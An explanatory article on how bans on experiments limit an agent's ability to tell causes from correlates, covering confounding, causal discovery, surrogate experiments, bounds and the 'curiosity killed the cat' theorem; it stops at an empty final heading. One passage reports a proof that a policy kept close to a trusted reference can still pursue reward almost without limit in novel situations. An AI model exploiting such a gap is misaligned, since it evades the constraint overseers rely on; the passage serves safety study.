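# Restricting exploration and learning which actions cause outcomes

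## Causes, correlates and what a ban on experiments takes away

Restricted exploration means forbidding a learning agent from trying some of the actions available to it. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. The reasons are usually practical. A wrong dose can kill a patient, and a robot that drives into a lake can't be run again. But trying things out is the most direct way to learn what causes what. An agent that is only allowed to watch, or to repeat what others did, has to infer causes from patterns in a record.

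Those patterns mix levers with correlates. A lever is a variable that changes the outcome when the agent sets it. A correlate is a variable that varies with the outcome in the data, whether or not setting it changes anything. A correlate is spurious when it looks like a lever but isn't one. Much of the research on telling levers and correlates apart comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. The program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

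### Seeing a valve open and opening it

A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but forcing the needle down won't cause one. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, used this example to show that ordinary probability theory doesn't distinguish reading the dial from moving it, because conditioning on "the reading is x" gives the same answer in both cases. Pearl therefore adds a second kind of conditioning. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y under an intervention, in which somebody sets X to x from outside.

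A causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B, shows how the two probabilities differ. In an example from *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an arrow runs from eating fruit to vitamin C and another from vitamin C to freedom from scurvy. Setting a variable by intervention deletes every arrow that points into it, because its usual causes no longer decide its value, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. So P(healthy | fruit) is the probability of health among sailors who ate fruit, whatever else was different about them, while P(healthy | do(fruit)) is the probability of health on a ship where every sailor has to eat it.

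The two come apart when there is a confounder, a common cause of an action and an outcome that makes them correlate without one causing the other. Take a factory machine that is healthy half the time. Operators open a valve in 80% of runs when the machine is healthy and in 20% when it is not. Output is good in 90% of healthy runs and 30% of unhealthy ones, whatever the valve does. A thousand runs would then look like this on average:

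| Runs | Number | Good output | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, valve open | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Healthy, valve closed | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Unhealthy, valve open | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Unhealthy, valve closed | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| All with valve open | 500 | 390 | 78% |
| All with valve closed | 500 | 210 | 42% |

Someone who reads only the last two rows sees a gap of 36 points in favour of the open valve. None of it comes from the valve. Open-valve runs do better because 80% of them took place on a healthy machine:

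P(good | open) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

Setting the valve by hand cuts the arrow from health to valve. The machine is then healthy in half the runs, as it always was, and the result is the same in either position:

P(good | do(open)) = P(good | do(closed)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60

An analyst whose data include machine health can calculate the 60% figure without running an experiment, by averaging the success rates at each level of health, weighted by how common each level is. In symbols, with Z for health, P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the values z. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (Lattimore and Ong, 2018) applies the same formula to preschool and high-school graduation, where family background affects both. The causal effect is then identifiable, which means it can be computed from the kind of data available, given the assumptions. Whether an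 effect is identifiable does not depend on the sample size.

Remove the health column and the formula has nothing to work on. Imagine a rival machine with no confounder, whose valve really does lift good output from 42% to 78%. Its record of valve positions and outputs is identical to the first machine's, and a million more rows would leave the two just as hard to tell apart. Lattimore and Ong put the general point bluntly: "there is no test for confounding" in observational data. (Some graphs do allow a way round a hidden common cause, if one knows the graph.)

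Setting the valve's position by coin flip can show whether the valve affects the outcome, because no property of the machine, recorded or not, can influence the choice. Fifty runs in each position would normally be enough here, since a true gap of 36 points is nearly four times the standard error. But suppose that an open valve on an unhealthy machine can burst a pipe. The operators open the valve on an unhealthy machine in 10 runs out of 100, while the coin does so in 25. A careful owner would therefore forbid some of the runs the experiment needs.

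### What caution can mean

Writers on safety use "cautious" for at least three different things, and they affect causal learning differently.

Restricted data collection means forbidding some actions while the agent is learning. Most work on safe exploration is about this kind of restriction. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) tolerates poor performance during learning but requires the agent to stay within the safety limit in every episode from the start.

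Pessimistic valuation judges each action by a low estimate of its value, and lowers the estimate further where data are scarce, but it does not forbid any action. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. They note that this penalty is the bonus an exploring agent would add, with the sign flipped. The method is best suited to offline learning, where an agent learns a policy from a fixed record and takes no new actions.

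The remaining form keeps behaviour close to that of a trusted person or system, the reference policy. Developers apply this principle when they train language models by reinforcement learning. They usually measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is roughly how much evidence the actions give an observer that the new policy chose them rather than the reference. It grows large if the new policy often does something the reference almost never does. In practice the reference tends to be a learned imitation of the trusted person, and a good imitator cannot rule out much in a situation without precedent. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can therefore pursue reward almost without limit in such situations and still count as close.

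The algorithm of Wendl and colleagues combines all three. It explores until a pessimistic forecast of accumulated harm reaches a set limit, then switches to a conservative reference policy.

Three kinds of agent would handle the valve differently, even if each had the same thousand recorded runs and no data on health. A pessimist that subtracts two standard errors rates the open valve at about 74% and the closed one at about 38%, so it opens the valve. An agent that copies the operators' overall habits, without seeing what they saw, opens the valve in a random half of its runs. Because this choice is random, its own results will soon show 60% good output with the valve open or closed. An agent banned from opening the valve gets 60% good output with it closed, compared with 42% in the record. It learns that the record is misleading, but still has no measurement of the open valve. Whether caution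 makes an agent more prone to act on spurious correlates therefore depends on the kind of caution, even for one machine, and on where the correlate came from.

### Where spurious correlates come from

Learning from records produces confounded correlates, like the valve, whenever the earlier decision-maker knew something the records leave out. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that selecting the cases where the earlier agent took a given action also selects the hidden circumstances that led it to do so. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces this in an Atari game. The demonstrator could see its opponent, but the learner's recordings masked the opponent. Shots down the centre then looked better than they were, and standard learners performed worse when the recordings were added to their training.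 More recordings of the same kind would not have removed the bias.

A correlation can persist without a hidden variable when an agent's experience is so narrow that it never sees one thing without the other. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a green and a purple goal. A signal at the start gives the colour of the right goal, and the agent can remember it. But once an agent has settled on one route for each colour, it can forget the signal, because its route indicates the colour. This habit is optimal as long as the agent stays on its route. When the researchers added ice that made agents slip from one route to the other, performance fell, and the agents could no longer pick the right goal. These agents had been free to explore at first, but their experience narrowed as they settled on successful routes. Freedom to experiment therefore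 does not guarantee that an agent will avoid this kind of error, though a ban on unfamiliar routes would narrow its experience further.

Language models can also learn habits from irrelevant cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which web search helps to answer, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for a code interpreter. They added an irrelevant tag, resembling a web index reference, to the factual questions only. After training, the model searched the web on 0.9% of grade-school mathematics problems without the tag and on 40.1% of the same problems with it. Accuracy barely changed (84.4% against 83.0%), which helps explain why training had not corrected the habit, since a needless search rarely loses the model its reward. Tags that hinted at programming had little effect when added to the mathematics problems. Yang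 and colleagues link this to the model's slow progress on mathematics, because shortcuts formed only for the tool it had learned to use well.

Chance correlates come from small samples. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly zero, and the noise in one trial has a standard deviation of 1. The record holds a hundred trials of each of nine actions and a single trial of the tenth. The tenth will have the highest average in slightly more than two out of five such records, and when it does, it will look worth about 0.9. Jin and colleagues use a similar case to explain why an agent that simply takes the best-looking action does badly offline, and they prove that a suitable penalty removes the problem. Their proof assumes that each recorded reward depends on the past only through the recorded situation and action. A hidden machine state breaks that assumption, which is why the pessimist above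 still opened the valve.

More data of the same kind would fix only the problem of the chance correlate. Correcting the maze habit requires more varied data, and resolving the valve case requires either the missing data column or an intervention.

### False levers and missed ones

An agent can go wrong about causes in two ways. It can mistake a correlate for a cause, as when it opens the valve in every run, expecting good output 78% of the time and getting it 60% of the time. It can also miss a real cause, which in the factory is the health of the machine. Repairing the machine before every run makes output good 90% of the time, but an agent that isn't allowed to touch the machine can never learn this by trial.

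Caution often makes an agent less likely to rely on an action that doesn't cause the outcome, but more likely to overlook one that does. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pessimistic policy as avoiding actions that the data cover poorly "even if the true value in those regions might be high". This protects the policy from flukes, but it also rules out any good action that nobody has tried enough. The first error is easier for an agent to discover, because relying on an ineffective action produces disappointing results, at least if the agent keeps count and its experience is varied enough. An agent that avoids an effective action gets no results that could correct its belief.

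Such corrections can also come from sources other than experiments. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of someone who has felt the heat of a fire and knows that a stove works by getting hot, and who can therefore infer that the stove burns without touching it. An agent forbidden to experiment may still learn what an action causes in this way, though the inference is only as good as the analogy. For language agents, *CIVeX* (2026) proposes checking each action beforehand and then either carrying it out, rejecting it, running an experiment of bounded risk when the data cannot identify the effect, or abstaining.

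### The question in AI alignment

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It took up the conflict between learning and safety under the name "safe exploration", a term already used in earlier surveys of reinforcement learning. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) asked how to build agents that respect safety constraints during initial learning as well as in normal operation. They explained that this is difficult because an agent that does not yet understand its environment cannot predict what its actions will do.

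Leike and colleagues used a small grid representing an island as their test. A robot has to reach a goal, and it breaks if it enters the water. At every step it receives its distance from the nearest water, so it has enough information to avoid ever entering it. They trained two standard algorithms for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than a hundred times during training. Neither had a mechanism for using the distance reading, so the result is a baseline for ordinary trial and error and provides little evidence about methods built for that purpose.

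In a short forum post, the AI researcher David Krueger worried that an AI that learns human values by watching may learn the wrong causes. Many people imagine AI learning this way because they don't want a system to act in the world before its values are right. Suppose that happiness depends only on the level of an invented brain chemical, "Utopamine", and that people smile when the level passes a threshold. A system that observes all this will find that smiling is correlated with reported happiness, and may conclude that smiling is partly responsible for it. It might then try to make people smile in order to make them happier.

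Commenters replied that observation sometimes does reveal causal direction. In their example, the chemical causes both smiles and happiness, and each variable also has its own independent noise. Smiling then doesn't help predict happiness among people with the same level of the chemical, but the chemical and happiness stay correlated among people who smile equally. That pattern rules out many causal graphs. One commenter thought it would leave two, but the standard count is three, as Lattimore and Ong illustrate with a three-variable case. The chemical may cause both smiling and happiness, or the causes may run in a chain through the chemical in either direction. If smiling raises the chemical and the chemical raises happiness, making people smile would make them happier. The same commenter noted that knowing which change came first could decide between the graphs.

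The reply weakens Krueger's example, in which the system measures the chemical and could notice that smiles add nothing to its predictions. It does less to answer the underlying worry, because a system that doesn't measure the chemical has only two columns of data and a correlation, like the reader of the valve records. Krueger concluded that it may be important to work out how to make an AI whose values are still unaligned safe enough to carry out the interventions that value learning requires. Another commenter doubted that the problem would last, and asked whether an AI could become capable enough to be dangerous without first solving similar problems.

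## What can be proved when some interventions are forbidden

In Krueger's smiling example, three causal graphs fit the observations, and making people smile would make them happier in only one of them. More observation can't settle which graph is right, but an experiment can, so how much a ban keeps us from learning depends on which experiments it forbids. For many graphs, one can work this out on paper before running any experiment.

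### Why observation leaves several graphs standing

If smiling is A, the chemical is B and happiness is C, the three graphs are the chain A → B → C, the fork A ← B → C and the reverse chain A ← B ← C. The collider A → B ← C produces a different pattern, in which A and C are uncorrelated overall but correlated among cases with the same B. For example, if a lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

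Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and independence tests on passive data can't tell them apart. Two graphs are equivalent if they have the same links, ignoring arrowheads, and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes aren't directly linked. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2019) describes this standard criterion.

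Even this much rests on assumptions, including that no hidden confounder affects two of the measured variables, that the graph has no feedback loops, and that faithfulness holds. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph and not from a numerical coincidence. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure directly but also calms the patient, which lowers it by exactly the same amount. The data would show no correlation between the two, and a learner that assumed faithfulness would wrongly delete the arrow from the drug to blood pressure.

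How much ambiguity remains depends on the graph. For small graphs, an equivalence class has fewer than four members on average (*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, 2013), and about a quarter of the classes have only one (*Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models*, 2019). But densely linked graphs dominate such averages. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) proves that in sparse random graphs, where each variable has only a few neighbours, the expected size of a class grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. The proof uses pairs in which a variable without causes is the only cause of its neighbour. The arrow between them can point either way without changing any independence, so twenty separate pairs allow more than a million graphs. Hidden causes and feedback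 loops also make the classes exponentially large.

### A ban on one variable, and a ban on two

In the three-variable case, each graph predicts which variables will respond when somebody sets A, B or C from outside:

| True graph | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A → B → C | B and C respond | C responds | No response |
| Fork A ← B → C | No response | A and C respond | No response |
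| Reverse chain A ← B ← C | No response | A responds | A and B respond |

Setting B identifies the graph in one experiment, because a different set of variables responds under each graph. Now suppose the agent may set only A. If B and C respond, the graph is the chain. If neither responds, the graph could be the fork or the reverse chain, and repeating the experiment won't show whether B causes C or is only correlated with it, even when C is the outcome that matters. The agent also can't know beforehand whether the ban will prevent it from identifying the graph, since setting A is enough if the graph is the chain.

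If the agent may also set C, it can tell the reverse chain from the fork, because B responds to C only in the reverse chain. So a ban on setting B alone adds at most one experiment here. A ban can add more when the forbidden variable is a hub. For example, a hub linked to ten other variables, with no colliders, leaves eleven possible graphs. Setting the hub identifies the right one in a single experiment. If the hub is off limits, the agent has to set the neighbours one at a time and may need to set all ten.

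### Choosing experiments step by step

Active causal discovery is the general procedure for choosing experiments in this way. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Use passive data to find the links and the colliders, and leave the direction of every other link open.
2. Score each permitted experiment by how much it would reveal.
3. Run the experiment with the best score and see which variables respond.
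4. Work out any further arrows that follow by logic.
5. Return to step 2, until every link has a direction or no permitted experiment can add one.

Two common scores for an experiment are the number of arrows it would settle and the expected reduction in uncertainty about the graph, measured in bits. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.) The second score requires a starting probability for each graph. If the three graphs above are equally likely, setting B always settles two arrows and yields 1.58 bits, while setting A settles one or two arrows, 1.33 on average, and yields 0.92 bits. Both scores favour B here. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (Gamella and Heinze-Deml, 2020) points out that methods that count arrows usually assume that the first step was free of errors and that every experiment gives a perfectly clear result. The probabilistic methods require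 exact knowledge of what each intervention did, and they take a lot of computation even for small graphs.

The logic in step 4 can make many experiments unnecessary. If an experiment has shown A → B, B and C have a link of unknown direction, and A and C have no link, then the arrow must run B → C. The alternative would make B a collider, which the passive data would already have revealed. In graphs shaped like a tree without colliders, nearly all the inferred directions come from this rule. Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2017), in *Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Discovery from Fixed Number of Experiments*, prove that setting the root, the one variable without causes, gives the direction of every arrow in such a tree. In a chain of ten variables, setting the fifth settles six of the nine arrows, while setting the last settles only one. A ban on setting upstream variables therefore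 tends to leave more arrows unsettled than a ban on setting downstream ones.

Elrefaey and Pan's *From Observation to Orientation* (2025) turns the choice in step 2 into an optimization problem. The program picks the set of variables that would update the most links, within a budget for each round and a limit on how many variables the experimenter can set at once. It treats a prohibition as another constraint. It still needs measurements of all the relevant variables and reliable independence tests.

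An agent that wants to influence one outcome doesn't need the whole causal graph. Gamella and Heinze-Deml look only for the outcome's direct causes, and they never intervene on the outcome itself. They rely on the fact that the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way whatever happens to the other variables. Their method tests every set of candidate causes, rejects each set whose relationship to the outcome changes between experiments, and reports only the variables that appear in all the remaining sets. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the reported variables include no false causes. If none of the permitted experiments affects anything upstream of the outcome, however, the method reports no causes. A ban on some interventions can therefore make the agent miss real causes, but the guarantee against false ones still holds, provided that no hidden variable affects both the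 outcome and its direct causes.

### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) show how many experiments are needed in the worst case in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, first presented in 2005. Under the assumptions above, if there are more than two variables and each experiment sets only one, N variables need at most N − 1 experiments. Some graphs need that many, whatever order the experiments are run in. If an experimenter can randomize many variables at once, each independently of the others, ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1 experiments are enough, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a hundred variables, the two figures are 99 and 7.

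An experiment can show that X causes Y only if it sets X and leaves Y free. If Y doesn't respond, then either Y causes X or the two have no link, and an experiment that leaves both free distinguishes these possibilities. Suppose there are eight variables, numbered from 0 to 7 in three-digit binary. The first experiment sets every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in some digit, so at least one experiment sets exactly one variable in each pair. The fourth and last experiment is passive observation, which leaves every pair free.

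Limits on the number of variables per experiment fall between these extremes. Eberhardt and colleagues show that if each experiment can set at most k of the N variables, and k is below N/2, then (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k experiments are enough. They also state that this many are necessary in the worst case, but *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) describes the formula only as an upper bound, and a small example supports that reading. With sixteen variables and at most four per experiment, the formula gives seven experiments, but six are enough. One variable is never set, and six others are set once each, one per experiment. The remaining nine are each set twice, once in experiments 1 to 3 and once in experiments 4 to 6, with a different combination for each variable. Every experiment then sets four variables, and for every pair of variables, one experiment sets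 exactly one of them and another sets neither.

The guarantee still holds if experiments on a single variable are banned, because experiments on the other N − 1 cover every pair. It can fail if the ban covers two linked variables. When no other variable lies causally between them and the rest of the graph doesn't indicate the direction of their link, no experiment on the other variables can reveal it.

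Worst-case results can make bans look more harmful than they usually are. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) analyses experiments on randomly selected variables, which can also model bans that fall at random. In densely linked random graphs, the expected share of arrows whose direction is not recovered shrinks towards zero as the number of variables grows, but in sparse graphs the proven bound on that share does not shrink. The *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) measures language model agents against the smallest number of experiments that would reveal the true graph, which someone who already knows the graph can calculate.

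Eberhardt and colleagues assume unlimited data for each experiment in all their counts, and call their bounds "combinatorial rather than statistical". The bounds don't cover hidden causes or feedback, though they conjecture that N single-variable experiments always suffice when there are hidden causes.

### A ban as an infinite price

An agent often already has a causal graph and wants to know the size of one effect in a system with hidden common causes. *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* (Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2022) assigns a cost to intervening on each variable and looks for the lowest-cost set of experiments that makes the effect identifiable. A forbidden variable gets an infinite cost. If the lowest total cost is infinite, no combination of permitted experiments will identify the effect.

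The obstacles they search for are called hedges. A hedge is a group of variables that includes the outcome, in which every other member is upstream of the outcome and hidden common causes connect all the members. As long as a hedge remains, two models can agree on all the available data and disagree about the effect. Intervening to set one of the upstream members breaks the hedge. The algorithm of Akbari and colleagues looks for the cheapest set of variables that breaks every hedge. It finds a few hedges, solves the problem for those, checks whether any hedge is left, and repeats. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph, but in their simulations the algorithm often needed only a few rounds.

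One of their results is that if a variable acts directly on the outcome and also shares a hidden cause with it, every solution must include an experiment on that variable. This applies to the valve, because it may act directly on output, and machine health, which the records leave out, affects both. With the current measurements and assumptions, the valve's effect can therefore be learned only by setting the valve. If that is banned, learning the effect requires a new measurement or a further assumption.

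Adding up costs for individual variables can't express every safety rule, because two drugs may each be harmless alone but deadly together. Elrefaey and Pan (2024), in *Causal Discovery by Interventions via Integer Programming*, assign a separate cost to each combination of variables, so a designer could forbid the pair and allow each drug alone. Their program is for learning the whole graph and assumes no hidden causes. For single effects, *Fast Proxy Experiment Design for Causal Effect Identification* (2024) includes a fast method for finding the lowest-cost experiment after which ordinary statistical adjustment works. In bandit problems, where an agent learns a good action by repeated trial, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes that an intervention that was never worth considering may need to be considered once a better one is unavailable.

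### Experimenting on something else

A permitted experiment on one variable can sometimes replace a forbidden experiment on another. *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) uses the example of cholesterol and heart disease. Doctors can't directly set a person's cholesterol level, but they can randomize diet. In the paper's graph, diet affects cholesterol and cholesterol affects heart disease. One hidden cause affects both diet and cholesterol, and another affects both diet and heart disease.

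Observation fails in this graph even though the researchers have recorded everyone's diet. Ignoring diet leaves it as a common cause of cholesterol and a correlate of heart disease. Comparing people with the same diet is no better, because diet is a collider between the two hidden causes, and holding it fixed makes them correlated. Randomizing diet cuts both hidden causes off from it. Cholesterol still varies within each group, but now for reasons unconnected with heart disease, so a plain comparison inside the group gives the causal effect. In symbols, with X for cholesterol, Y for heart disease and Z for diet:

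P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x, do(z)) = P(x, y | do(z)) / P(x | do(z))

An invented trial with a thousand people on each diet might give these results:

| Diet | Cholesterol | People | Heart disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fat | Low | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Low-fat | High | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Ordinary | Low | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Ordinary | High | 700 | 140 | 20% |

The trial shows that lowering everyone's cholesterol would cut heart disease from 20% to 10%, even though no one set a cholesterol level. The formula should give the same answer for either diet, so if the answers for the two groups had differed by more than chance allows, the graph would be wrong.

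Bareinboim and Pearl prove that the substitution works exactly when the effect is already identifiable from observation or some of the variables open to experiment meet two conditions. Those variables must affect the outcome only through the forbidden variable, and the effect must become identifiable once all arrows into them are removed from the causal diagram. The method fails if an inherited trait raises both cholesterol and the risk of heart disease, because randomizing diet does not separate cholesterol's effect on heart disease from the trait's. *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability* (2018) extends the approach to several experiments that each measure only some of the variables, and relates it to transferring effects from one environment to another.

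### Answers without setting the variable

Sometimes researchers can't run even a surrogate experiment. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the example of stress in pregnancy, which they can't induce to see how it affects the fetus. Three older methods can still give an answer, but each depends on an assumption that the data usually can't confirm.

Back-door adjustment gave the 60% figure for the valve when the records included machine health. It assumes that the measured variables block every route by which the action and the outcome could be correlated without one causing the other, and that none of those variables is an effect of the action. Both valve positions must also occur at every level of health. If operators never opened the valve on an unhealthy machine, the records would contain no evidence of what happens when they do.

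Front-door adjustment works when the common cause is hidden, provided that the analyst can measure how the action has its effect. Take a different machine, whose valve improves output only by raising the pressure. Pressure is high in 90% of runs with the valve open and in 10% with it closed, and as before the valve is open in half of the runs. Health is missing from the records and affects the valve and the output but not the pressure. Output is good in 80% of open-valve runs and 40% of closed-valve runs, which split up by pressure as follows:

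| Valve | Good output at high pressure | Good output at low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 82% | 62% |
| Closed | 58% | 38% |

Comparing pressures at the same valve position removes the influence of health, because health can be correlated with pressure only through the valve. Averaged over the two positions, output is good in 70% of runs at high pressure and 50% at low pressure. Opening the valve would then give 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%, and closing it would give 52%. The true effect is 16 points, while the raw records suggest 40. The general formula, with M for the pressure, is

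P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

This answer assumes that the valve affects output only through pressure, and that no hidden factor influences both pressure and the valve, or both pressure and output. Pressure also has to vary at each valve position. If each position always produced the same pressure, two of the four combinations of valve position and pressure would have no data.

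The third method uses an instrument, a variable that shifts the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Randomized diet is an instrument for cholesterol, and it helps when the surrogate method fails. If an inherited trait affects both cholesterol and heart disease, the comparison within each diet is misleading, but randomization still balances the trait between diets. In the trial above, the share of people with low cholesterol is 30 percentage points higher on the low-fat diet, and the rate of heart disease is 3 points lower (14% against 17%). If we assume that low cholesterol lowers everyone's risk by the same amount, that amount is 3/30, or 10 percentage points. A weaker assumption, that the low-fat diet never raises anyone's cholesterol, gives an answer only for the people whose cholesterol depends on the diet. The agent doesn't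 have to do the randomizing itself, since a lottery or an arbitrary rule imposed by someone else may work just as well.

### Bounds when nothing identifies the effect

When none of these assumptions is credible, the data still limit how large the effect can be. In the original valve records, 39% of all runs had an open valve and good output, and 11% had an open valve and bad output. Nobody knows how the other half would have turned out with the valve open. If all of them had gone badly, the rate of good output with an open valve would be 39%, and if all had gone well it would be 89%. For a closed valve, the same reasoning gives 21% to 71%. Opening the valve could lower the rate of good output by as much as 32 points or raise it by as much as 68. With one yes-or-no action, one yes-or-no outcome and no further assumptions, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

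Even a partial experiment helps. An agent that is allowed to close the valve but not open it will measure 60% good output with the valve closed, which narrows the effect of opening it to between −21 and +29 points. That range is half as wide as before, but it includes zero, so the agent still can't tell whether the valve affects output.

In *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, Maringgele and Etesami (2026) ask which experiments would narrow such bounds the most within a budget, again giving impossible experiments an infinite cost. They rate each experiment by how much it is guaranteed to narrow the bounds, whatever its result. As an example, they estimate the effect of physical activity on staying free of diabetes, using 5,833 complete records from a US health survey and an assumed causal graph. With observational data alone, the effect could be anywhere from −44.5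 to +41.9 points. An experiment that made people active would narrow that range by at least 50 points, and one that made people inactive by at least 36.

The ranking changes when an analyst can also establish how many people would get diabetes because of physical activity. With that knowledge, the inactivity experiment guarantees 78 points of narrowing, while the activity experiment still guarantees only 50. An ethics committee would be more likely to forbid making people inactive, which would leave a guaranteed width of about 36 points instead of about 8. If the analyst accepts that activity never causes diabetes, the effect lies between 7.4 and 41.9 points with no experiment at all. The survey data can't rule out zero without that assumption. These calculations assume that the graph and the survey percentages are exactly right.

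### Limited doses and finite data

Real experiments give noisy results, and an agent has to decide when to stop. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *FOCUS*, start with no data at all, choose each experiment in the light of earlier results, and stop when the evidence for one graph and its effect sizes reaches a chosen level of confidence. Their setting is limited to linear effects with bell-shaped noise and no hidden causes. They prove a lower bound on the expected number of samples, which for high confidence levels is roughly

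log(1/δ) / C

where δ is the permitted probability of error. C is the rate at which the best mix of experiments builds up evidence against the rival model that is hardest to exclude. A ban removes experiments from the mix, so C can only fall. If some rival predicts the same data under every permitted experiment, as the fork and the reverse chain do when an agent may set only A, then C is zero and no sample is large enough. Their algorithm also insists on trying every available experiment about √t times in t rounds, so a designer would have to strike forbidden experiments off the list beforehand.

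Safety rules often limit the size of an intervention rather than the choice of variable. Xu and Zhang show that the most informative experiments can always be found at the two ends of the permitted range. An intervention shifts the other variables in proportion to its size, and the evidence grows with the square of the shift, so halving the largest permitted intervention can make an experiment need up to four times as many samples. Some methods depend on large interventions. In *DODO* (Gregorini, Boldrini and Valerio, 2025), an agent sets every variable in turn to twice the largest average value it has observed, so that responses stand out from the noise. The agent recovered simulated graphs better than methods that only observe, except when the budget was very small.

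*Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) plans several experiments ahead so that the whole sequence stays within a budget and within what is feasible at each point. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) measures each intervention by its distance from the observed state of the system, and examines whether all the models that fit the data predict the same results for every intervention within a given distance. If they do, an agent that stays within that distance can predict the results of its actions without knowing which model is right. For any two rival models, there may also be a smallest distance at which their predictions are certain to differ, and an agent that must stay closer than that has no guarantee of telling them apart.

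## What can be proved about agents that an experiment could destroy

An agent allowed to move further from familiar conditions may learn which of two rival models is right, but it may also be destroyed or left unable to act. The experiment counts given so far all assume that the agent survives to run the next experiment. Without that assumption, some theorems show the danger of exploring too much, and others show what an agent loses by exploring too little.

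### Trying everything

An agent that is certain to do well in every environment has to try everything, including whatever can destroy it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves this for a very general kind of agent. The agent acts in an endless series of steps and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. Its environment never resets, can behave in any way that a computer program could simulate, and may react to everything the agent has done. The agent's value at any moment is the average reward it can expect from then on, with earlier rewards weighted more heavily.

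Strong asymptotic optimality guarantees that, in every such environment, the gap between the agent's value and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This is less demanding than it sounds because the comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent at the bottom of a pit with no exit counts as optimal, since no agent could do better from there.

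Cohen and colleagues also assume the real environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action that brings near-maximal reward forever. They then prove that, with probability 1, any event will either happen or become inaccessible to an agent with the guarantee. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never gets a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

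The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a robot presses a red switch nine times and then never again, although the switch stays within reach. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the tenth press, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program could simulate this world, so the guarantee covers it. The two worlds differ only after a press that the robot never makes, so it can't tell them apart and behaves the same way in both. In the second world its value stays clearly below 1, although pressing the switch would raise it to 1. This gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The robot therefore has to press a tenth time, and by the same argument an eleventh. The argument works for plans of any length, provided that a program could carry them out and that they start from a recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

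Suppose that one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot each time. The chance of surviving N attempts is at most 0.99 to the power N, which is 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500. Since the robot never stops repeating the plan, it eventually destroys itself, unless it first becomes permanently unable to carry out any such plan. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that state incapacitated, though they grant that nobody would use the word for a chess program just because it can't destroy itself. The theorem still applies to a robot that fences off a lake if it could take the fence down again, because the lake would still be accessible and taking down the fence would be one more plan to try.

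The theorem doesn't specify when any of this would happen. A simpler agent might explore with probability 1/t at step t, so that it explores infinitely often but ever more rarely. If each exploration has a 1% chance of destroying it, the agent has an 87% chance of surviving its first million steps, and its chance of survival falls to one half only after about 10³⁰ steps. This agent doesn't have the guarantee, because it can miss events that are rarer than its explorations. For a machine that will run for a few years, the rate of exploration may matter more than what happens in the limit.

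The proof also depends on far-fetched worlds. An agent that considers it very unlikely that the tenth press of a switch leads to paradise can stop pressing, but it then loses the guarantee. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) had shown that an agent called Inq meets the guarantee. The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to go on one. Through these expeditions it comes to have little uncertainty about the result of any course of action, and so learns which variables are levers, but the same expeditions eventually destroy or incapacitate it.

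### One trial that settles everything

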